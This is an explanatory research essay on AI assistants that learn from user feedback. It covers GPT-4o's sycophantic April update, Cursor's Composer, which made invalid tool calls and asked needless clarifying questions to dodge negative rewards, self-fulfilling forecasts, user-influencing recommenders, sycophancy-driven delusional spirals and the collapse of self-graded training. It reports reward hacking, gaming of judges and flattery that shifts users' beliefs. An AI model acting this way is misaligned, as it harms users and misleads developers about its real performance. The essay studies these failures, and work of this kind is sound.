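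The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to continue conversations and too quick to validate the user. The reporters write that performance metrics outweighed these objections. Their account is stronger evidence that retention affected the launch than OpenAI's mention of "usage patterns", but it doesn't show that retention was decisive. HH also did best on users' preferences, so either measure could explain why OpenAI launched it.

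If the final test compared five versions, for example, choosing one supplied about 2.3 bits of selection, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no decision. But the test could select flattery only if training had already produced it.

The same investigation reports that OpenAI's teams concluded the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. This is more definite than OpenAI's published account, but the article doesn't describe how the teams tested it.

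Users' ratings may have influenced GPT-4o long before April. People involved in its training told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had taught the model from head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, December 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*; text also in a blog post by Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The company called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

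The Journal's sources said that early versions trained heavily on these preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. OpenAI kept using the method in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. If this is right, April's thumbs signal added to an existing emphasis on what users liked, and removing the April update would not have removed that emphasis.

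The restored version seems to have had the problem too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a March release, called GG, which OpenAI had kept partly for its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*).

It is still unclear why the update did well in the A/B test but drew complaints within two days of release. OpenAI's point about use changing over time may explain part of it, since flattery can become tiresome, but two days leaves little time for a slow change of mind. The users who complained publicly may also have differed from those in the test, or they may have reacted to examples that others posted. A test average can also look good even if a large minority strongly dislikes the product.

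The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders had received worrying emails in March, so an update that lasted only a few days in April can't have caused those earlier conversations. Other versions of GPT-4o may have contributed, but the reported cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. This is a much smaller share than the 2% in the therapy-talk simulation, although vulnerability to flattery is probably more common than either condition.

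Usage remained a goal after the rollback. In October 2025, according to the Times, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal's report as reposted by Low, Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems, and that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from becoming too influential.

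OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, citing falling use. People briefed on the decision also said the company had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Mint republished as *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*.

### Reward hacking in a coding assistant

Cursor's model, Composer, learns from user reactions that are easier to check against the quality of the work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It tests the new model for serious regressions before releasing it. The post is undated, but Daily Dose of DS places it in March 2026.

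In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which alone may have improved users' reactions. In Chai's tests, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

Jackson and colleagues found two forms of reward hacking in Cursor's model, Composer. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so these failures never received a negative reward.

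If a successful attempt scores 1, a failed one scores −1, and the model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a genuine attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call effectively scores zero. Training discourages failed attempts but not broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second problem was that Composer asked too many clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of writing code. Questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured them even when the model should have started work. The editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

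The morning assistant could develop the same habit. If users can mark a claim as wrong but can't mark a question as useless, the assistant may stop saying "you slept an hour less because of late messages" and start asking "how did you sleep?" Its disagreement rate would fall, but it would also give users less useful information.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live training because real users notice when the model isn't helping. That is plausible for coding, where a program may crash or a user may delete a bad edit. It is less convincing for advice about relationships or health, because a person can accept a false explanation for months without seeing anything fail. Their argument also assumes that the reward measures what users want, which it didn't in either case.

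### What caused the changes?

The simulation by Williams and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that feedback caused a model's harmful behaviour. They controlled which simulated users rewarded bad advice, and the model learned to treat those users differently. Because they had designed the users, they could be confident about the cause, but they couldn't show how often real people would give such feedback.

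Chai compared groups of real users, so it can attribute the longer conversations and higher retention to the reward model, but it can't tell whether those changes helped or harmed anyone. Cursor's causal evidence is weaker. The company reports that the behaviour stabilised after it changed a reward rule, which supports its diagnosis, but it doesn't describe a control group that kept the old rule.

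OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o compared whole versions of the model, so they can't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI could have retrained the April update without that signal and compared the two models for sycophancy. It could also have trained versions with other combinations of the changes to test the effects of memory and fresher data, and whether the changes caused a problem only together. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison, and outsiders don't have the training data to run one.

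## What happens when the assistant changes the user it learns from?

When an assistant learns from its own user, its messages change what the user believes, does and wants, and the changed user produces the data for the next update. The assistant's predictions can become more accurate, and its ratings can rise, because the user has changed to fit the assistant. Testing on fresh data won't reveal this, because that data also comes from the changed user.

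### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose the morning assistant predicts the chance that its user will work that evening and arranges her day to match. When the predicted chance is high, it moves her dinner reminder later and saves unanswered messages for eight o'clock. Without these changes, she works on 20% of evenings. When the assistant predicts p, she works with probability 0.2 + 0.6p.

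The first version learned from her uninfluenced evenings, so it predicts 0.2. That prediction raises her rate to 0.32. The developer retrains on the new data, and the process repeats:

| Version | Prediction | Her actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 0.435 | 0.461 |
| After many rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Retraining stops changing the prediction when p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. The assistant is then calibrated, because she works on half the evenings when it predicts a 50% chance. But she now works two and a half times as often as before. The gap between prediction and behaviour shrank with every version, from 0.12 to 0.072 to 0.043, so a developer watching it would have seen steady improvement.

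The end point is sensitive to how strongly she responds. If her rate were 0.2 + 0.75p, retraining would settle at 0.8.

Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a repeating cycle in which a developer optimises a model and deploying it then shifts the data. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when drivers follow a prediction of the fastest route and congest it. According to the survey, performative prediction is not merely Goodhart's law under another name. The evening example supports this, because the assistant's predictions still accurately measure the user's behaviour, although they never measured whether she ought to be working in the evenings.

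Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently make accurate predictions of social events regardless of how the predictions influence the outcome. He also shows that these predictions are often undesirable.

Although calibrated, the prediction is also less accurate than it could be. Squared error, a common score for forecasts, is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if she works, 0 if she doesn't). Here it comes to 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.20 when p is 0 or 1. Retraining has therefore led to the prediction with the largest error, because each round fits her current rate without accounting for how the next prediction will change it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example in which repeated retraining converges on the point of highest average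 loss.

An assistant that took its own influence into account could do better by always predicting 0, which leaves the user working on 20% of evenings, or by always predicting 1, which pushes her to 80%. Both strategies have an error of 0.20, so the score does not favor the one that leaves her alone.

### When a learner exploits its influence

Ordinary retraining changed the user's habit even though nothing was searching for ways to change it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learner starts to exploit such changes. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news recommender can change who uses the service, for example by showing inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away, or it can change what a given reader likes. Either change can make clicks easier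 to predict.

An assistant has an incentive to change its user whenever the change would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learning method wouldn't discover it even with plenty of training and capacity. A method that uses only the immediate result of each action will usually miss a benefit that arrives later.

The researchers built two small tests in which the benefit does arrive later. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the error on the other number in the next round. In the other test, the learner can gain half a point now but lose a full point in the next round. The researchers set it to maximize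 only its score in the current round, so it should always take the half point.

Plain learners almost always behaved as intended. Under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, learners often gave up points in the current round to gain more in later rounds, especially in large populations. The scoring had not changed, but the copying step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier choices.

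One method, Q-learning, failed without any copying step. It estimates the value of each action from experience, and in three of five runs the learner passed up the half point about 80% to 90% of the time. If a learner mostly repeats its last action, it usually passes up the half point after having passed it up the round before, which scores 0 points a round. When it takes the half point, it has usually taken it the round before too, which scores −0.5. Passing it up therefore gets the higher estimated value, even if the learner ignores the future.

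The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing a topic increased users' interest in it, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests further and faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. Compared with ordinary recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained this way caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't find the incentive to change users.

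Krueger and colleagues' simulation shows that a different training procedure can make a learner exploit changes in its users, even when the score stays the same. It can't show how much real recommenders change people, because they programmed the simulated users to change. They tried to prevent the exploitation by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none later benefited from its own influence. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the simulated recommender.

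A product team can add a similar outer loop without thinking of it as training. Suppose the developer of the evening forecast tries three versions for a month each and keeps the one with the lowest error. The calibrated version has an error of 0.25. A version that always predicts work has an error of only 0.20, because its users have started working on 80% of their evenings. Choosing among three versions is far weaker selection than repeated copying within a large population, but a month is long enough for a version to change its users' habits and lower its error as a result.

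### Whose preferences should the assistant satisfy?

Scoring the assistant on what the user wants instead of on accuracy avoids these problems only if there is one answer to what she wants, but the assistant may be able to change that answer.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have found that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

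To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of decision-making in reinforcement learning. In the standard model, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from one fixed function. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change which state she is in. The same action can therefore be good under one of her reward functions and bad under another.

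Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now scores a day of conspiracy theories at −100 and a day without them at 10. One day of exposure turns him into a believer, who scores a day of conspiracy theories at 100 and a day without them at −100. A day without them turns him back. Over ten days, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

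| Who judges each day | Conspiracy theories every day | Left alone every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is on that day | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

"Satisfy Bob's preferences" could mean any of these rows, and the rows differ on what the recommender should do. More data about Bob wouldn't help, since the example already assumes perfect knowledge of what each version of him wants.

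Existing training methods implicitly correspond to different rows. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks are closest to the middle row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Standard RLHF is closest to the bottom row, because people judge an answer after reading it, and the answer may have influenced their judgement. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it resembles the top row. All three matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

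Even the top row, which looks safest because the recommender gains nothing by winning over a later Bob, can give it a reason to influence him. If Bob is already a believer when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the reward model later may not help, because a Bob who has remained a believer will repeat his earlier preference. Honouring someone's first wish can also make him miserable. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will dislike being one. An assistant that optimises for his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway.

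Changing how far ahead the assistant looks doesn't solve the problem either. If each day is judged by Bob as he is that day, conspiracy theories score lower than the alternative over two days (0 against 20) but higher over three (100 against 30), so a short horizon protects him. However, a misleading headline gets a click today and reduces trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon will learn to avoid clickbait. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

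The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a serious flaw in each. The most cautious objective lets the assistant act only if every version of the person it could bring about would judge the result at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition, so the assistant has to do nothing.

Another of the eight definitions picks one version of the person as the proper judge. The true goal for the morning assistant is an example, since it is the user's benefit as she would judge it on reflection and with full information. This rules out relying on the judgment of a deceived user. But Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can put a person into that ideal state and ask her, and they doubt that a single correct answer exists. The definition therefore gives the developer an aim but no quantity to train on.

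### How flattery could mislead a perfect reasoner

Bob's example assumes that exposure changes his mind. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how a chatbot that aims only to agree with a user could change her beliefs. The paper uses "delusional spiralling" to mean growing confidence in a false belief over a long conversation. The simulated user makes no errors of logic and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

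The conversation is about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, and the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round goes as follows:

1. She states an opinion, chosen in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
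3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply reports a fact at random. A sycophantic reply reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reported fact multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Twelve more facts against vaccines than for them would take her from undecided to over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0% to 100%.

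Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when every reply was, half the users ended up convinced of the falsehood. A chatbot that always agrees supplies no information about vaccines, so the opinion a user voices first determines where she ends up. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random instead of tailoring them to the user's opinion. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate, so the agreement does harm beyond that of the false statements.

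Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the spirals without eliminating them. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports her 40% of the time. A chatbot that always picks the more agreeable of two true facts can support her 64% of the time, because only one of the two has to be on her side, so most of the facts she sees favour her false belief. By the same arithmetic, once she firmly holds that belief, selectively chosen facts will on average deepen it if more than about 42% of replies are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, but treat it as only a rough guide.

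### Why suspicion is only partial protection

Next they simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot.

This helped a great deal. On average, she learned roughly how sycophantic the chatbot was and discounted its replies accordingly. But spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, spirals declined because replies that followed her opinion so closely made the sycophancy easy to detect.

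This user has trouble interpreting a run of agreeable replies, because the chatbot may be flattering her, or it may be impartial and she may be right. A moderately sycophantic chatbot passes on some real information, so she is correct to give its replies some weight, but in an unlucky conversation that weight is enough to lead her to the wrong conclusion. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made matters worse for her than letting it invent claims. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selective truth is harder to detect than invention.

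Probability theory limits this risk. If a suspicious user starts undecided and understands the chatbot correctly, including how likely each sycophancy rate was at the outset, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99. This is an average over the possible rates, so the chance can be higher for some of them. For an unsuspecting user, the risk rises to 1 in 2. Suspicion therefore removes most of the danger in the model, but even a small risk matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Real users may also misunderstand the chatbot, in which case the limit does not apply.

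### Do real conversations follow the model?

The best-known cases look like what the model describes. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks of using a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them but kept spiralling, according to the New York Times reports that Chandra and colleagues cite. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

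These cases show that suspicion doesn't always protect people, but they can't show why. The men may have weighed the evidence as the simulated user did, or they may have wanted the conclusion to be true. Reporters also write about conversations that went badly, so people who became suspicious and closed the app aren't counted.

Experiments support individual steps in the model. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people seem to have mistaken flattery for an impartial opinion, as the model's unsuspecting user does, and they became surer of themselves. Sharma and colleagues' Claude logs also fit the model, since beliefs usually became distorted through confirmation of an existing suspicion, though severe cases were rare.

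None of this tests the whole spiral, because the logs behind those findings covered a single week and the experiment tested one conversation. A direct test would assign people to chatbots with different rates of sycophancy and follow their beliefs over many sessions, to see whether small initial leanings grew into opposite convictions.

The model also leaves out other sources of evidence. Chandra and colleagues present their perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well a person could resist, but that simulated user can't consult a doctor or relative. A less logical person who can may be safer, and Torres lost some of that protection when he cut off his family. The model could also understate the risk, because its simulated chatbot treats everyone alike, whereas the models in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to single out the users who would reward bad advice.

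In research that Chandra and colleagues cite, detecting a chatbot's sycophancy made some participants more sceptical, while others accepted it. One of those who accepted it described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

### Influence that people want

That participant may have been right about his own case. People pay teachers, coaches and therapists to change what they believe, do and want. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be the whole point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Auto-induced shift can also be good. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm whose crash predictions turn out wrong because drivers heed them and brake.

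Carroll and colleagues give a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge turns her into energised Diana, who scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are identical to Bob's, yet most people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the rewards and how they change can give both answers.

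The evening forecast has the same ambiguity. Two users could have identical logs after an assistant raised their working evenings from 20% to 50%. One, who is trying to finish a novel, might be delighted, while the other, whose family has stopped waiting for her at dinner, would want the assistant to stop.

The two cases differ partly in whether the user asked for the change. The novelist chose the direction herself before the assistant had any effect on her. Approval that comes only afterwards is much weaker evidence, since Bob the believer also approves. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent how much Diana likes a nudge, but it has no direct way to represent her view about whether anything should turn her from one Diana into the other.

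How an assistant changes its user also matters. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes of mind that result from good arguments or evidence. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the user were told how it works. A coach can tell a client that he is going to push her when she feels like quitting, and the push still works. But a chatbot that selects facts to match the user's opinion relies on her believing they are a fair sample. The assistant could tell its user that its forecasts had raised her evening work from 20% to 50% and ask whether she wanted that to continue, and the novelist would say yes.

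Asking first still defers to the user's earlier self, who may have been wrong. When Alice asks for fast food, she may be giving in to the temptation she wanted help with, or she may have sensibly decided that her diet was making her unhappy. A friend would judge from knowing her, and would sometimes get it wrong. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

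An assistant that caused the change is in a worse position than the friend. If it spent months soothing Alice's worries about her health, it is partly responsible for her new request. To find out how much it influenced her, the developer needs to know what she would have wanted without the assistant, which her log doesn't record.

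## What happens when an assistant grades its own insights?

In experiments on mathematics, a model that grades its own answers usually improves for a while and then gets much worse, even as the grades it gives itself keep rising. It improves at first because its most consistent answers tend to be correct, but it later gets worse because training rewards consistency whether or not the answer is correct.

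A developer might try self-grading because the user reacts to too few insights, and nobody can look up why she slept badly on Tuesday. Suppose the assistant has inferred that late messages are cutting into her sleep. It could grade that insight in four ways, all of them self-validated:

| Reward | How the claim about late messages earns it |
|---|---|
| Verdict | A second prompt asks the same model whether the records support the claim, and it answers yes |
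| Confidence | The model assigned high probability to its own words as it wrote the claim |
| Agreement | The model explains Tuesday night 32 times, and this is the most common explanation |
| Acceptance | The user taps "agree" after the assistant has suggested the claim |

Acceptance involves another person, but she is reacting to an idea the assistant gave her. The other three need no user, and researchers have mostly tested them on problems with known answers, so they can check the model's grades against those answers.

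### Rewarding the most common answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without showing it any solutions. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model answers each of 16 problems 32 times.
2. For each problem, the most common final answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right.
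3. Every attempt that reached that answer scores 1, and every other attempt scores 0.
4. One reinforcement learning update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

This can work even when most of the labels are wrong. Suppose 4 of 32 attempts at a hard problem give the same wrong answer, 2 give the right one, and the other 26 are scattered over other wrong answers. The most common answer becomes the label, so 4 attempts wrongly score 1 and 2 wrongly score 0. But the other 26 correctly score 0, so 81% of the rewards are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case where only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training but 92% of rewards were.

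At its peak, Shafayat and colleagues' model was about twice as accurate on new problems as it was before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained with the true answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, just as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The collapsed model wrote a string of essentially random words followed by a final answer that was nearly the same for every problem. The optimisation had worked as designed, because a model that gives one answer to everything always agrees with itself and earns the highest possible reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* with a model that answers "0" to every problem.

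A wrong label does much more damage once the model's answers converge. If 30 of 32 attempts give the same wrong answer and a majority vote makes it the label, at least 30 of the 32 rewards are wrong. In one majority-vote run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, checked whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem, and nearly every setting ended in decline. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data.

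### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns as it writes, so it needs no vote. The simplest version multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Another averages their logarithms. A third, self-certainty, uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions at each word are from giving every word the same probability, then averages the result over the answer.

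Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's words gives short answers higher scores. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-word answer but 0.005 for a 50-word one. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes that bias but gives repetitive answers higher scores, because a phrase the model has already written is easy to predict. Adding 50 repeated words, each with a probability of 0.99, to the 50-word answer raises the average from −0.105 to −0.058.

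He et al. saw both failures in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The product reward led the model to give answers that were too short, while rewards based on average uncertainty led it to pad answers with repetition. The model declined more slowly when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting.

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using either confidence or agreement alone as the reward. Either way, its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, eventually fell to 0%. When they combined the two rewards and put a limit on changes to the 2% of words most responsible for the loss of variety, the model still had about 89% of its peak score after 340 steps. Without that limit, the combined reward also failed, at around step 240. Combining two rewards can therefore delay a collapse because each makes the other harder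 to exploit, but both still come from the same model.

### Why the model grows surer of what it already believed

He and colleagues explain these results as sharpening, in which training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. Suppose the morning assistant blames late messages in 40% of its drafts about Tuesday, a crowded calendar in 35%, and something else in 25%, and the most common explanation gets the reward. If each round of training multiplies the odds of that explanation by 2.7, its share of drafts rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, even though the assistant hasn't read any new records.

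He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's share approaches 100%, provided it stays in the lead and every update increases its share. They also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model had started with, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice for the better and once for the worse.

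Sharpening is one way an assistant can drift towards confirming its own conclusions. If its first guess about a user is usually right, sharpening makes it more useful because it hesitates less. Otherwise, sharpening makes its errors harder to correct.

### When majority votes do track the truth

The sharpening argument deals with one problem at a time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this leaves out most of what training does. Each update adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to one shared set of weights. They estimate that a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, and the overall harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

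Suppose each problem in a batch of 100 pushes the weights by 1 in the direction that correct labels would, and 30 of the problems have wrong labels that each add an error of size 3. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, as in a random walk, and total about 3 × √30, or 16, against a useful push of 100. If they all point the same way, they total 90. In a batch of 10,000 problems with the same share of wrong labels, the useful push is 10,000, unrelated errors total about 164, and errors in the same direction total 9,000. A bigger batch therefore shrinks unrelated errors relative to the useful push, but not errors that point the same way.

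Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the update from majority-vote labels with the update from true answers on the same attempts. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models they examined. They then corrupted the true rewards on purpose:

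| Rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped according to answer length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values slightly above 1 come from estimation error.) The length rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right, so its errors all favoured brevity. At an error rate of about 30%, the rule pushed the model away from the truth, but the same number of random errors did not harm the direction.

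Learning from other problems can also correct a wrong vote. On a held-out set of 134 hard problems, the starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

This result is compatible with the collapses, because Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of individual updates over a short run. They trained only one of the five models, reported results to step 20 and left out a later stretch in which the model's answers became sharply more random. By step 20, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a wider set of problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers had raised it to 84.5%. The errors from successive steps were also starting to add up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

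The studies differ less than their step counts suggest. Twenty steps of 256 problems make 5,120 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. Shafayat and colleagues also used smaller batches, which may have let fewer errors cancel, since Wilson and colleagues estimate that, for their main model, the useful push begins to dominate at a batch size of about 40 to 50 problems. Nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

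Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions, or when a model keeps returning to the same problems. Both conditions seem likely for a personal assistant. Its records contain messages and meetings but not arguments at dinner, so when an argument ruins a user's night, the assistant will tend to blame something in its records. It may also apply the same popular theory about screens and sleep to every user. Adding more mornings to a batch would not cancel out these errors, because they would all point the same way. A loop that re-examines one person's life also meets the second condition, since it keeps returning to the same problems.

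### How many outside answers prevent a collapse?

Shafayat and colleagues needed surprisingly few correct answers to catch the collapse in their experiment. They held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known solutions, and used them to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on all the test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample identified a stopping point close to the best for each. The 174 answers never entered training, so they couldn't improve the reward.

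The model needs more help to keep training beyond that point. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. In another study, the majority answer could earn a reward only after a program that checks formal proofs had verified it. That model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for one trained on the true answers.

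Shafayat and colleagues also found two ways to stabilise training without outside answers. One was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they identified by how strongly the starting model's attempts agreed. This prevented collapse through three passes over those problems. The other was to take the majority labels once from the starting model and never update them. The model then couldn't raise its reward by changing the labels, and it did about as well as with updated ones.

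Wilson and colleagues found less support for frozen labels, which in their measurements were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less of the useful update. Both findings may be right, since one concerns stability over a long run and the other progress at a single step. Frozen labels also preserve the starting model's errors. A developer who froze the assistant's first impressions of a user would stop its later judgements from adding new errors to the labels, but would keep training it towards the old ones.

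### Asking the model for a verdict

Self-grading by verdict works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues tried it on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 24 from 2, 3 and 4 can take some searching, but checking that 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 takes one line of arithmetic. The model wrote a solution, then a second prompt asked it whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward.

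The model's verdicts became less reliable at around step 200, when it found wrong solutions that its own checks approved. Their reliability then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. A version of the model with instruction training (practice at following requests) improved from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%. Without that training, the model learned from only one of the two checking prompts. He and colleagues count this check as an external reward because arithmetic settles the question, but it still depends on the model doing the arithmetic honestly.

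The claim about late messages has no such shortcut. To check whether they caused a bad night, the model has to rely on the same incomplete records it used to propose the explanation. If it overlooked the argument at dinner the first time, it will overlook it again.

Using a separate model as the judge helps only if the judge makes different mistakes and is hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that nine leading judge models shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent votes. They also describe a model that learned to answer almost every question with the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve anything that began like reasoning. In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge had marked as correct.

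### What happens when the rubric asks for support

A judge can also follow its instructions exactly and still train the wrong behaviour. Besides auditing people's preferences, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a judge's rubric, its written marking guide, affects sycophancy. They began with 3,602 values that earlier researchers had catalogued in real conversations between people and AI. An automated search picked 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers.

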